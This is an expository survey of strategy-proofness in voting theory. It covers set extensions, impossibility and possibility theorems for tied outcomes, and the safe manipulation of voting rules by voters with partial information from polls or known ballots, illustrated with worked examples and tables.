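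Salvador Barberà, Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen studied such voters in *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences* (2001, with a corrigendum in 2005). In their model, a ballot ranks sets of alternatives instead of single alternatives, so a rule can use much more information about each voter. If voters may have any utilities and expect any odds in the draw that picks a winner from the elected set, every unanimous and strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. If all voters expect a fair draw, one more kind of rule is possible, which elects the favourites of two fixed voters. These two get their shared favourite if they agree, and otherwise each has an even chance of getting their own. If either of them lied, it would only replace their favourite with something they like less.

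Adding a third such voter would make the rule manipulable. Suppose the three voters' favourites are a, a and c, and the first voter has the utilities above. If the first voter votes honestly, the result is {a, c}. If she votes for b instead, the result is {a, b, c}, because the second voter's vote keeps a in the set. With these utilities and a fair draw, the first voter prefers the larger set.

Stephen Ching and Lin Zhou (2002) kept ordinary ballots that rank alternatives. As Brandt and Lederer explain, Ching and Zhou call a rule strategy-proof only if the set elected when a voter is honest is at least as good for that voter, under Fishburn's extension, as every set the voter could get by lying. A rule therefore fails if the extension cannot compare the set from honest voting with one of the others. Equivalently, no voter would gain by lying, whatever their utilities and whatever fixed weights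 they think decide the lottery that picks the winner from the set. Only dictatorships and constant rules, which elect the same set at every profile, meet this requirement.

Ching and Zhou's theorem allows constant rules because it does not assume unanimity. Adding unanimity leaves only dictatorships, as in the first theorem of Barberà, Dutta and Sen. Rules with two privileged voters appear only in their second theorem, because it requires everyone to believe in even odds. A voter with other beliefs could manipulate these rules, as the two-voter example shows.

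In the opening example, the Condorcet rule fails Ching and Zhou's test only because Fishburn's extension does not rank {a, b, c} against {b}. Requiring honesty to be safe for every possible voter is reasonable if the aim is a guarantee. But even when a rule fails the test, an outsider may be unable to infer from any voter's ranking that the voter has a reason to lie.

### Set-monotonicity and the Kelly extension

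Kelly's extension makes the fewest comparisons, so impossibility theorems that use it need strong further conditions. In 1977 Jerry Kelly and Salvador Barberà independently proved such a theorem about rules that also apply to shortlists. For each profile, these rules use one relation of "beating" between alternatives, and from any shortlist they elect everything that nothing else on the list beats. If this relation is transitive, so that x beats z whenever x beats y and y beats z, the rule is manipulable, apart from some exceptions. (The exceptions must include the Pareto rule, which elects every alternative that is not below the same rival on all ballots. It is a rule of this kind, and Feldman showed that it is strategy-proof.)

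Majority voting does not fit this description, because a can beat b while b beats c and c beats a. Kelly himself thought the theorem might be a reason to criticise the condition on shortlists, rather than a sign that no reasonable strategy-proof rules exist. Another theorem by Barberà from the same year covers rules under which a tied winner becomes the sole winner if one voter moves it up. Such rules almost always produce a single winner, and the only common ones are Borda and the closely related Black's rule.

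Both authors left open whether good rules exist outside these classes, and Brandt found some using a condition called set-monotonicity. A rule is set-monotonic if the set of winners stays the same whenever a voter moves a losing alternative down. Plurality violates this condition. If two voters rank abc, two rank cab and one ranks bca, then a and c tie. If the last voter moves the loser b below c, then c wins alone, which this voter prefers to the tie.

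Brandt proved that every set-monotonic rule is strategy-proof under Kelly. An example shows how the proof works. Suppose a voter with the ranking abcd could change the winners from {b, c} to {a, b} by reporting dbac. The ballot bacd differs from the honest one only in that a is lower, and a is not in {b, c}, so reporting bacd must leave b and c as the winners. But bacd differs from the false ballot only in that d is lower, and d is not in {a, b}, so the winners must also be a and b. This is a contradiction, so the voter cannot manipulate the rule in this way.

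In general, let w be the voter's least preferred member of the set that the lie produces. If that set is better under Kelly, every honest winner is w or below w. The intermediate ballot puts w and everything above it on top, in the order of the false ballot, and then everything below w, in the honest order. To reach it from the honest ballot, the voter only moves down alternatives above w, all of which lose at the honest profile. To reach it from the false ballot, the voter only moves down alternatives below w, all of which lose at the false profile. The honest and false ballots must therefore produce the same result. The proof also works for groups of voters who lie together.

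The top cycle is a set-monotonic rule. It elects the smallest set whose members all beat every alternative outside it by a majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins alone. If three voters have the rankings abcd, bcad and cabd, the rule elects {a, b, c}, because a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and all three beat d. When a voter moves a losing alternative down, the contests between winners don't change and every winner still beats every loser, so the rule elects the same set.

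The bipartisan set is usually more decisive. It is defined by a game in which two parties each nominate an alternative, and the party whose nominee a majority prefers wins. The rule elects every alternative that a party nominates with positive probability in some equilibrium of this game. It is set-monotonic, and its winners belong to the top cycle.

Set-monotonicity is sufficient for strategy-proofness under Kelly's extension, but not necessary. If a rule is strategy-proof, so is any rule that always elects at least the same alternatives and names a sole winner at exactly the same profiles, because larger sets are harder to compare. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every resolute rule that elects Condorcet winners sometimes rewards abstention. Brandt points out that the top cycle and the bipartisan set avoid this problem under Kelly's extension.

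### What survives under stronger extensions

The top cycle remains strategy-proof under Fishburn's extension. Suppose a lie shrinks the set of winners from Y to a smaller set X inside it. This is an improvement only if the voter ranks everything in X above the rest of Y. The honest ballot then already gives X as much support against the rest of Y as any ballot could. Since X beats the rest of Y after the lie, it also did before the lie. X also beat everything outside Y, because all of Y did. The top cycle before the lie would therefore have been inside X, which contradicts the assumption that it was Y. A similar argument covers lies that bring in new winners.

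Brandt and Brill worked out which known rules cannot be manipulated under each extension. The table combines their results with the test for optimists and pessimists. All entries apply when voters submit rankings without ties.

| Rule | Kelly | Fishburn | Gärdenfors | Optimists and pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omninomination | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | strategy-proof |
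| Pareto rule | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | manipulable | strategy-proof |
| Condorcet rule | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | manipulable |
| Top cycle | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | manipulable |
| Bipartisan set | strategy-proof | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable |
| Plurality | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable |

Peter Gärdenfors showed in 1976 that omninomination and the Condorcet rule are strategy-proof under the extension now named after him, and wrote that he could find no acceptable rule that was more decisive, though the top cycle is one. He also claimed that the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and all Pareto-optimal alternatives otherwise, is strategy-proof, but Brandt and Brill found a counterexample. Suppose four voters have the rankings cdba, cdab, abcd and abcd. There is no Condorcet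 winner, and d is the only alternative that is not Pareto-optimal, because everyone prefers c to it, so {a, b, c} wins. If voter 1 reports dcab instead, every ballot ranks a above b and one ranks d first, so the winners become {a, c, d}. Voter 1 prefers d to b, so replacing b with d is an improvement under Gärdenfors' extension. Fishburn's extension does not rank the two sets, because voter 1 prefers c to d.

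The top cycle can elect an alternative even when every voter prefers the same other one. Suppose the rankings are abcd, bcda and cdab. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so the rule elects all four, although every voter prefers c to d. Brandt and Lederer avoid this by first removing every alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative, and then applying the top cycle to the rest. They show that the resulting rule is still strategy-proof under Fishburn. Reversing the two steps makes the rule manipulable.

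The repaired rule depends on whether a preference is unanimous, which cannot be determined from majority margins alone if the number of voters can vary. Brandt and Lederer prove that, among rules that use only the margins, the top cycle is the only one that is strategy-proof under Fishburn, elects each non-empty set at some profile, and gives the same result when every voter is duplicated. A rule that meets these conditions therefore ignores the size of each majority, even though the margins include it. This result requires a variable number of voters. If the number is fixed, a large enough margin shows that a preference is unanimous, and the Pareto rule also meets the conditions.

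In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) counted a manipulation as successful only if it raises the voter's expected utility for every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. Even under this test, with enough voters and alternatives, no rule that breaks ties by a fair draw meets all three of these conditions: it is strategy-proof, it always elects the Condorcet winner alone when there is one, and it never elects an alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative.

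### Voters who rank some alternatives as equal

So far every ballot has been a strict ranking, but Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer see little reason to assume this. A voter who cares mainly about the environment may find all parties that deny climate change equally unacceptable, and few people can put twenty candidates in a strict order. If ballots may contain ties, Kelly's extension counts X as better than Y if every member of X is at least as good as every member of Y and at least one comparison is strict. Most of the positive results for strict rankings no longer hold when ties are allowed.

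Brandt proves that if there are three or more alternatives and voters may rank some of them equally, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner alone is strategy-proof under Kelly. With three alternatives a, b and c, the proof uses nine voters. For each alternative, two voters rank it last and the other two alternatives equal. The remaining three voters have the rankings cab, abc and bca. Some alternative must win, and since the profile is symmetric between the three, suppose b does.

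If the two voters who rank b last both report acb, a beats b by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 4, so a wins alone. Suppose they make this change one after the other. If the first change removes b from the winners, the first voter gains, because b is the only alternative they dislike. If b still wins, the second voter gains from the second change. Either way, the rule is manipulable. The argument applies to the top cycle and the bipartisan set as well as the Condorcet rule. Brandt's general proof needs three voters for every alternative, but Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer show that four voters are enough.

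Omninomination and the Pareto rule remain strategyproof under Kelly's extension when ballots contain ties, but they often elect many alternatives. The Pareto rule elects every alternative whenever two voters have exactly opposite strict rankings. Three theorems by Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer suggest that electing many alternatives is hard to avoid. With ties, an alternative is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A nominator is a voter who always has at least one of their top alternatives among the winners.

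The first theorem is about rules that use only the positions of each alternative on the ballots, as positional rules do. With at least four alternatives and three voters, or five alternatives and two voters, no such rule is both Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof under Kelly. The proof shows that strategy-proofness would make every voter a nominator, and that this is impossible. To see why it is impossible, suppose voter 1 ranks a and b equal first and c and d equal last, voter 2 does the reverse, and everyone else ranks a first and the rest equal. Then b cannot win, because a is at least as good for everyone and better for some. Swapping b with c on the first two ballots gives each alternative the same positions overall, so the winners must stay the same. After the swap c cannot win, so it cannot win on the original ballots either. Swapping b with d instead rules out d. Only a can win, so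 both of voter 2's favourites, c and d, lose, and voter 2 is not a nominator.

Their second theorem covers rules that depend only on how many voters strictly prefer x to y, for each pair of alternatives x and y. If such a rule is Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof, and there are at least three alternatives, then every voter is a nominator, so a single eccentric voter can always add a winner. This is not an impossibility result, because the Pareto rule satisfies all the conditions.

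The third theorem, which does not involve Pareto-optimality, concerns Condorcet losers, alternatives that lose every pairwise contest. With at least three alternatives and four voters, any strategy-proof rule under which each alternative can win alone must sometimes elect the Condorcet loser. The proof shows that a group that can always block its common last choice can also impose its common favourite. If the rule never elected a Condorcet loser, every majority could block its last choice and therefore impose its favourite, which leads to a contradiction. A strategy-proof rule can avoid electing Condorcet losers if it never elects a single winner, as with the rule that elects every alternative except the Condorcet loser, but then even a unanimous favourite has to share the win.

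These results do not show that every anonymous, Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof rule makes all voters nominators. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer give a counterexample that slightly strengthens the Pareto rule. Under their rule, an alternative that is among the favourites of n−1 voters can eliminate a rival that only one voter prefers to it, provided that at least two voters prefer it to the rival. A lone dissenter then no longer adds a winner. How much more decisive such a rule could become is still open.

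In *Strategyproof social choice when preferences and outcomes may contain ties*, Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2022) show that when ballots may contain ties, no anonymous and Pareto-optimal correspondence is strategy-proof under Fishburn's extension, where the final winner is picked by a fixed order that the voters do not know. The same holds when the winner is picked by a fair draw. They used a computer to encode the problem as a very large logical formula and show that nothing satisfies it. The Pareto rule is anonymous, Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof under Kelly's extension, so the impossibility arises as soon as voters know that the tie-breaker follows some fixed order.

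They also prove, assuming only Kelly's extension, that every Pareto-optimal rule that depends only on majority margins is manipulable. This can also be proved without a computer, from the second theorem of Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer. Suppose voters 1 and 2 rank a and b equal first, and everyone else ranks a first and b second. Pareto-optimality means that b loses. Now let voter 1 rank b first and a second, and let voter 2 rank a first and b second. The margins stay the same, so b still loses, although it is voter 1's only favourite. Voter 1 is therefore not a nominator, and the rule cannot be strategy-proof.

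## How to describe what a voter knows about the others

A voter who has not seen the other ballots can usually still rule out some of the ways the others might vote. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) represents her knowledge by an information set, which contains every profile of the other voters' rankings that she considers possible. The set always contains the true profile, and it contains no others if she knows all the other ballots. If she knows nothing, it contains all (m!)ⁿ⁻¹ possible profiles, where m is the number of candidates and n is the number of voters. A cautious voter lies only if the lie is safe, meaning that it does at least as well as the truth at every profile in the set and better at one or more.

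Judging a voting rule requires considering every information set a voter might have, so Conitzer and colleagues work with a collection of these sets. If the voter is fully informed, the collection contains a one-member set for each profile. If she knows only which alternative leads among the other voters, it contains one set for each possible leader.

Listing every profile in an information set is rarely practical. With five alternatives and ten voters, the other nine can submit 120⁹ (about five quintillion) profiles. Researchers therefore describe information sets indirectly, for example by what an opinion poll reveals.

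### What a poll rules out

In the model of Reijngoud and Endriss, a pollster asks every voter for a ballot and publishes some fact about the resulting profile. A poll information function π specifies what the pollster publishes for each profile, such as the winner or the scores. Voter i hears the announcement π(b) and knows her own ballot bᵢ, so her information set is

{c : π(bᵢ, c) = π(b)},

where c stands for a profile of the other voters. To find the set, she adds her own ballot to each conceivable profile of the others, works out what the pollster would then have published, and keeps the profiles that match the actual announcement. The model assumes that she answered the poll honestly and that she expects the others to vote as they told the pollster. (Real pollsters ask only a sample. Reijngoud and Endriss suggest representing this by leaving some voters out of the published information.)

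For a given ballot bᵢ, the information sets that a poll produces never overlap, because each profile of the others leads to exactly one announcement. Conitzer and colleagues allow any set of profiles, whether or not a poll could produce it.

### Does the announced winner include the voter's own ballot?

The two models also differ in whether the current winner that a voter knows depends on her own ballot. In the model of Conitzer and colleagues, it is the winner before she votes, so it depends only on the others' ballots. Reijngoud and Endriss include her ballot.

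Consider a plurality election with four voters, in which voter 4 has the ranking cab. She learns that b is the sole winner and wonders whether to vote for a, her second choice, instead of c. Suppose first that the announcement covers only the other three voters. Then at least two of them voted for b, which leaves three cases:

| Votes of the other three | Result if she votes for c | Result if she votes for a | Effect of the lie |
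|---|---|---|---|
| b, b, b | {b} | {b} | none |
| b, b, a | {b} | {a, b} | better |
| b, b, c | {b, c} | {b} | worse |

If the third vote went to a, she gains by helping a tie with b. But if it went to c, her honest vote would have tied her favourite with b, and voting for a lets b win alone. Since she can't tell which case she is in, the lie is not safe.

Now suppose the announcement includes her honest vote for c. The last row is then impossible, because if the others had voted b, b, c, the pollster would have announced a tie between b and c. In the other two rows, voting for a either changes nothing or helps. She knows that c does not win even with her vote, so she loses nothing by voting for a instead.

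This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Conitzer and colleagues write that most voting rules, including plurality, are immune to manipulation by a voter who knows only the current winner. Reijngoud and Endriss find that such a voter can manipulate both plurality and Borda. Under Borda, a voter who ranks the candidates cab but reports acb moves one point from c to a and leaves b's score unchanged. If b won alone with her truthful ballot counted, c cannot win, so the change can only help her. If the announcement excludes her ballot, c may need that point to win.

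Both papers break ties by a fixed order. With four voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, b wins a tie against c, so in the last row b wins whether she votes for c or for a, and the lie is safe under both kinds of announcement. With a fifth voter, the two kinds of announcement differ again. If the other four vote b, b, c, c, alphabetical order makes b the leader among them. An honest vote for c then elects c, while a vote for a leaves b the winner.

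Whether an announcement would realistically include the voter's own ballot depends on the situation. Someone who votes last at a meeting may know who is ahead among those who have already voted, whereas a published poll may include her own answer. The difference doesn't matter if the announcement gives scores, the number of ballots of each kind or the exact size of every majority, because she can then subtract her own ballot.

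### Information that depends on the voter's own ranking

If the announced winner is computed from all the ballots, different voters learn different things from the same announcement. If b is announced as the sole winner of the four-voter election, a voter whose first choice is c can rule out that the others voted b, b, c. A voter whose first choice is a can't rule this out, but she can rule out b, b, a.

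The published version of Gori's paper (2021) covers such cases with a more general definition, which Berzi and colleagues adopt. An information function for voter i assigns a collection Ωᵢ(q) of information sets to every ranking q she might have. When her ranking is q, she can identify a set in Ωᵢ(q) that contains the others' true profile. An information function profile lists one such function for each voter.

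With outcome information, for example, each set in Ωᵢ(q) consists of all profiles of the others that produce the same set of winners X when voter i reports q. Results that are impossible for a given q have no information set. In a plurality election with two voters, a voter who ranks a first guarantees that a is among the winners, so she can never learn that b has won alone.

This definition includes both earlier models as special cases. The collections of Conitzer and colleagues are the case where Ωᵢ(q) is the same for every q, and a poll is the case where all voters hear the same announcement. The definition also allows some voters to know more than others. For example, a party official might know the scores while everybody else knows only the winner.

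Information sets may also overlap, as in an example from the 2019 draft of Gori's paper. For every pair of alternatives x and y, a voter knows only that the number of others who prefer x to y lies in a range of t consecutive numbers. If t = 2, she might know that the number is 2 or 3, or that it is 3 or 4. A profile in which the number is 3 fits both descriptions, so no poll information function produces this collection of sets.

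### From the full profile to nothing

Another example from Gori's draft shows how much different announcements leave open. Voter 1 of five has the ranking abc. Among the other four, one prefers a to b, one prefers a to c, and two prefer b to c. Only three lists of rankings fit these numbers:

- acb, bca, bca, cba
- abc, bca, cba, cba
- bac, bca, cab, cba

This is because exactly one of the four ranks a above c, and that voter's ranking must be acb, abc or bac. Each of these possibilities determines the other three rankings.

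Suppose the first list is the true one and the voting rule is Borda. With voter 1's ballot included, a has 4 points, b has 6 and c has 5. The table shows how many profiles of the other four voters remain possible for voter 1 at each level of information.

| What voter 1 knows | Profiles still possible |
|---|---|
| Full profile | 1 |
| How many voters submitted each ranking | 12 |
| Weighted majority graph | 48 |
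| Borda scores | 48 |
| Majority graph | 135 |
| One other ballot in full | 216 |
| Borda winner | 326 |
| Nothing | 1,296 |

Ballot counts give the number of voters who submitted each ranking, but not which voters they were. For example, four ballots, two of them identical, can be assigned to four voters in 12 ways. Under an anonymous rule, a potential manipulator doesn't need to know which assignment is correct, because she can work out the result of any ballot she might cast from the counts alone.

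The weighted majority graph gives the size of every majority, which is the information in Gori's example. It leaves all three lists possible, which correspond to 12, 12 and 24 profiles. The unweighted graph shows only that b beats both rivals and that c beats a. This is enough to find the Copeland winner, but not to predict the effect of a different ballot, because the graph doesn't distinguish a majority of one from a much larger one.

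The information in the scores depends on the voting rule. In this election, the Borda scores happen to be consistent with the same 48 profiles as the weighted graph, but plurality scores would be consistent with 192. People often know only the winner, which in this election still rules out about three quarters of the profiles.

A voter may also have information about particular people. Conitzer and colleagues mainly study a voter who knows part of each other voter's ranking. If there are three alternatives and she knows only that someone prefers a to c, that person's ranking could be abc, acb or bac. Her information set contains every combination of possible rankings, one for each other voter. Knowing everything and knowing nothing are the extreme cases. But incomplete rankings cannot express a fact that links two people, such as a poll result showing that exactly one of voters 2 and 3 ranks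 a first.

In an important special case, a voter knows some ballots in full and nothing about the rest. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman et al., 2025) proposes comparing rules by the smallest number of other people's reports that a participant must know before a safe lie becomes possible. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) argues that this approach is especially natural for rules that use only first choices. Knowing a ballot then means knowing one name, which people often reveal in discussions before the vote.

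*Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) applies the measure to Proportional Approval Voting, a rule for electing a committee with k seats. Voters name the candidates they approve of. Each voter gives a committee one point for the first member she approves of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on, and the committee with the most points wins. A voter may gain by leaving out a candidate who will be elected anyway, because her other candidates can then add more points to a committee's score.

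The danger is that the candidate loses without her vote. If she knows ⌈n/k⌉ ballots that each name this candidate and nobody else, this can't happen, and leaving the candidate out may win a seat for another of her favourites. If she knows at most ⌊n/(k+1)⌋ − 1 ballots, no such omission is safe. With 1,000 voters and ten seats, 100 known ballots can be enough, while 89 never are. The share of the electorate that she needs to know about thus shrinks as the committee grows. (For Sinay and Gonen, a gain means keeping every elected candidate she approves of and adding at least one more.)

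Polls can also be wrong or out of date. Meir allows for this by treating all scores within some distance of the published ones as possible, without distinguishing among them, and ruling out the rest. Suppose that in a poll of three voters, candidates a, b and c get 0, 2 and 1 votes. If at most one voter has changed their mind since, the scores may still be (0, 2, 1), or they may now be (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (0, 3, 0).

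Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, use several distances at once. In an example with 30 voters, they assign a weight of 0.5 to a small set of scores around the poll result, 0.3 to a larger set that contains it, and 0.2 to one larger still. Their model includes ordinary information sets, where one set has all the weight, and ordinary probability distributions, where only single results have weight. Some beliefs need a more general description, a set of probability distributions. For example, a voter may believe that each of two others is more likely to choose a than b, with no view about how much more likely. Plain information sets are enough for most questions about safe lies, because a lie that might hurt is unsafe however unlikely the harm is.

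### Which announcement tells a voter more

Reijngoud and Endriss call one poll information function at least as informative as another if, for every voter and every profile, the first function's information set is contained in the second's. Equivalently, a voter who knows her own ballot and the first function's announcement can always work out the second's. Ballot counts, for instance, are at least as informative as the weighted majority graph, which is at least as informative as the unweighted one.

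Veselova (2016), in *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?*, works out this order for several rules. She includes position counts, which state how many voters rank each alternative first, second and so on. In each of the following chains, every item is at least as informative as the next:

- **All positional rules:** ballot counts, position counts, scores, the order of the alternatives by score, the winners.
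- **Copeland:** ballot counts, weighted majority graph, majority graph, scores, the order by score, the winners.

The weighted majority graph also determines Borda scores. A ballot gives an alternative one point for every rival ranked below it, so the alternative's total score is the sum of its support in all pairwise contests. Position counts do not determine the winner under plurality with runoff or Hare's rule, because they do not indicate which remaining alternatives the supporters of an eliminated one prefer.

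Some levels of information cannot be ranked against each other. Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues point out in *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information* that one can't work out the plurality winner from the majority graph, or the graph from the winner. Gori's three lists show that even the weighted graph is not enough to determine the plurality winners. With voter 1's ballot included, all three lists give the same weighted graph, but the plurality winners are {a, b} for the first, {a, c} for the second and {b, c} for the third. Conversely, if the two bca voters in the first list ranked bac instead, the plurality winners would still be {a, b}, but a would beat c by four votes to one instead of losing by three to two.

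Position counts and the weighted majority graph are not comparable either. Gori's lists have the same graph but different numbers of first places. Position counts can also be the same when the graphs differ. For example, a voter's three colleagues might have either the rankings abc, bca and cab or the rankings acb, cba and bac. Each alternative is first once, second once and third once in both cases, so the position counts and Borda scores are the same. But every majority among the colleagues in the first case is reversed in the second.

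Gori's definition also has to work for information sets that overlap. Under it, Ω is at least as informative as Ω′ if, for every voter and ranking, each information set in Ω′ is a union of information sets in Ω. For polls, this agrees with Reijngoud and Endriss's definition. Full knowledge is at least as informative as anything else, because every set of profiles is a union of one-member sets.

The order matters because if voters can manipulate a rule with less information, they can also manipulate it with more. Suppose a lie is safe for some information set, so it helps at some profile in that set. Because the set is a union of a better-informed voter's information sets, one of those smaller sets contains this profile. The lie helps at that profile and does no harm at any other in the smaller set, so it is still safe. Berzi and colleagues prove this result for rules with ties and any extension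 rule. It follows that if a safe lie is possible for someone who knows k other ballots, one is possible for someone who knows k + 1, as *It's Not All Black and White* states.

This claim is about the rule as a whole. Endriss and colleagues note that in a particular election, extra information can also remove a voter's reason to lie. In the four-voter election, the cab voter has a reason to vote for a when she hears that b was the sole winner with her own vote counted. If she then learns that the other three all voted for b, she no longer has that reason, because b wins whatever she does.

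## When a misreport counts as manipulation under incomplete information

In *What You Know About People's Preferences Matters* (2018), van Oostveen describes five colleagues who choose a restaurant by the Borda rule. One of them ranks sushi first, burgers second and the local restaurant third. She knows that three of the others dislike fish and will rank sushi last, but knows nothing about the fourth's preferences. Sushi can therefore get at most 4 points, 2 from her and 2 from the fourth colleague. The other two restaurants get at least 11 points between them, so one of them gets at least 6. Since sushi cannot win, she reports burgers first and sushi second to make the local restaurant less likely to win.

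Her information set contains 48 profiles, because each of the three colleagues who dislike fish has two possible rankings and the fourth has six. In 8 of these profiles, her false ballot turns a win for the local restaurant into a tie with burgers. In another 4, it turns such a tie into a win for burgers alone. In the remaining 36, it makes no difference. Both changes are improvements for her under Kelly's extension, so lying may help her without any risk of a worse result.

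### A definition with two parameters

Berzi and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general definition. It has two parameters: an extension rule E, which determines how voters compare sets of winners, and an information function profile Ω, which determines what each voter may know. Write F(p, q) for the set of winners when the other voters' profile is p and voter i reports q. The rule F is manipulable relative to E and Ω if some voter i with true ranking q has a false ranking q′ and an information set ω in Ωᵢ(q) such that

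- F(p, q′) is better than F(p, q) for at least one p in ω, and
- F(p, q′) is at least as good as F(p, q) for every p in ω.

Both comparisons apply E to the true ranking q. If no voter has such a ranking and information set, F is strategy-proof relative to E and Ω. A false ranking that meets both conditions is a safe misreport.

The older definitions are special cases of this one. Under full information, every information set contains a single profile, so the second condition follows from the first, and the definition reduces to manipulability under E for a voter who knows all the votes. If F is resolute, F(p, q) and F(p, q′) each contain one alternative, and every extension rule orders such sets as the voter ranks their alternatives. The choice of E then doesn't matter, and the definition reduces to Gori's for single-winner rules. With full information and a resolute rule, it is the definition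 in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

### Why the lie must never hurt

The second condition comes from Conitzer and colleagues, who borrow dominance from game theory and define a safe lie as a ballot that dominates the honest one. They write that if no ballot dominates the honest one, a risk-averse voter might have little incentive to vote strategically.

This test doesn't require probabilities or, for a resolute rule, utilities. A safe misreport raises the voter's expected utility whatever utilities fit her ranking and whatever probabilities she assigns to the profiles in her information set, as long as she gives each one some chance. If a misreport does worse than honesty at even one profile, a voter who considers that profile likely enough will prefer to be honest.

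The price is that the test assumes a very cautious voter. Suppose the sushi lover knows only that two particular colleagues dislike fish. Her information set grows to 144 profiles, and the same lie has these effects:

| Effect of reporting burgers first | Profiles |
|---|---|
| Better result | 23 |
| Worse result | 15 |
| Three-way tie becomes a win for burgers | 8 |
| No change | 98 |

The lie does harm when sushi could have won or tied for first place. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the local restaurant might accept that risk, but the lie is unsafe, and would be even if only one profile were harmful instead of 15. Similarly, a supporter of a small party in a plurality election cannot safely desert it unless she can strictly rule out a tie for first place that includes her party, however unlikely that tie is. Many real voters desert small parties on much weaker grounds.

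Showing that a rule is manipulable in this sense is therefore a stronger result than showing that it is strategy-proof, because under a manipulable rule even the most cautious voter sometimes has a reason to lie. Bolder voters may still lie under a strategy-proof rule, and predicting what they will do requires a test that weighs gains against losses. Strategy-proofness also guarantees less than it does under full information, where a resolute rule is strategy-proof only if an honest ballot is at least as good as any other at every profile. Under incomplete information, it means only that no other ballot dominates the honest one, so voting honestly may still give a voter a worse expected outcome than lying.

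### Why one better case is enough

Without the first condition, a plurality voter who swapped her second and third choices would count as a manipulator, although the swap never changes the result. One profile in which lying helps is enough to give a voter a reason to lie, because the second condition ensures that lying never leaves her worse off. If she thinks that profile has any chance of being the true one, lying has a positive expected benefit.

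This reasoning assumes that lying itself has no downside. Van Oostveen observes that a voter whose lie turns out to be useless may have wasted effort or lost credibility. In the restaurant election, the lie is useless in three quarters of the possible profiles. In an election with millions of voters, the chance that one ballot matters can be so small that even a slight dislike of lying outweighs it. The definition doesn't account for this because it depends only on which profiles are possible, not on how likely each one is.

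A single combination of voter, true ranking and information set is also enough to meet the definition, so a rule can count as manipulable even if voters can hardly ever lie safely.

### Why an undecided comparison blocks manipulation

Berzi and colleagues point out that a lie that helps at one profile can fail the second condition at another, either because honesty gives a better set of winners there or because the voter cannot compare the two sets. Under a resolute rule, the voter can always compare the outcomes, because each is a single alternative and the voter ranks all the alternatives.

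Consider a voter with the ranking abc whose information set contains two profiles. Lying changes the winners from {b} to {a} at the first profile, which is better for her, and from {b} to {a, c} at the second. The Kelly, Fishburn and Gärdenfors extensions do not rank {a, c} against {b}, so {a, c} is not at least as good as {b}, and the lie does not count as manipulation.

One could instead require only that the lie is never strictly worse. Endriss and colleagues and van Oostveen word the condition in roughly this way, which is harmless because they study resolute rules. With tied winners, the choice matters whenever the extension leaves pairs undecided:

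| How the voter compares {a, c} with {b} | If the lie must be at least as good | If the lie must never be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided (Kelly, Fishburn, Gärdenfors) | not manipulation | manipulation |
| {a, c} better (optimist) | manipulation | manipulation |
| {b} better (pessimist) | not manipulation | not manipulation |

Both versions agree with the usual definition under full information, so that agreement cannot settle which is better. However, each misclassifies some lies under incomplete information. Suppose the two profiles are equally likely, a fair draw breaks ties, and the voter assigns 10 to a and 0 to c. Lying then has an expected utility of 7.5, the average of 10 for {a} and 5 for {a, c}. If she assigns 1 to b, lying is much better than honesty and helps at both profiles, but the stricter condition does not count it as manipulation. If she assigns 9 to b, honesty is better,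 but the laxer condition still counts the lie as manipulation.

An election under negative plurality with three voters and four alternatives gives a stronger reason to prefer the stricter condition. Voter 1, whose ranking is abcd, learns that b and c tie for the win if she votes honestly. This means that nobody ranked b or c last, and that at least one other voter ranked a last, since otherwise a would have won too. Either both of the other voters ranked a last, or one ranked a last and the other ranked d last. Voter 1 considers reporting abdc, which moves her last place from d to c.

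| Last places of the other two voters | Honest result | Result if voter 1 reports abdc | Kelly's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | {b, c} | {b} | better |
| a and a | {b, c} | {b, d} | undecided |

In the second case, the lie replaces c with d, voter 1's last choice. If a fair draw breaks the tie, this makes her worse off whatever her utilities are. Kelly's extension does not rank the two sets, but only because whoever breaks the tie might pick c from {b, c} but b from {b, d}. Under the laxer condition, the lie would count as manipulation, even though a voter who expects a fair draw would see that it could leave her worse off.

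Under the laxer condition, a voter would also lose a reason to lie by becoming able to compare more sets, which is strange. Gärdenfors's extension makes every comparison that Kelly's makes, and it also ranks {b, c} above {b, d}. The lie would therefore count as manipulation under Kelly's extension but not under Gärdenfors's.

### More information makes a rule more manipulable

Berzi and colleagues prove that a rule that is manipulable relative to E and Ω′ is also manipulable relative to E and any Ω that is at least as informative. Each information set in Ω′ is a union of sets in Ω. If a misreport never hurts the voter within a set in Ω′ and helps at some profile there, the same is true within the set in Ω that contains that profile.

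The condition about unions is essential. Suppose an information set ω′ in Ω′ᵢ(q) contains the profiles p₁ and p₂, and the lie helps at p₁ but changes nothing at p₂. If {p₂} were the only information set in Ωᵢ(q), it would be smaller than ω′, but the lie would not help there. The condition excludes this case because {p₂} alone cannot make up ω′.

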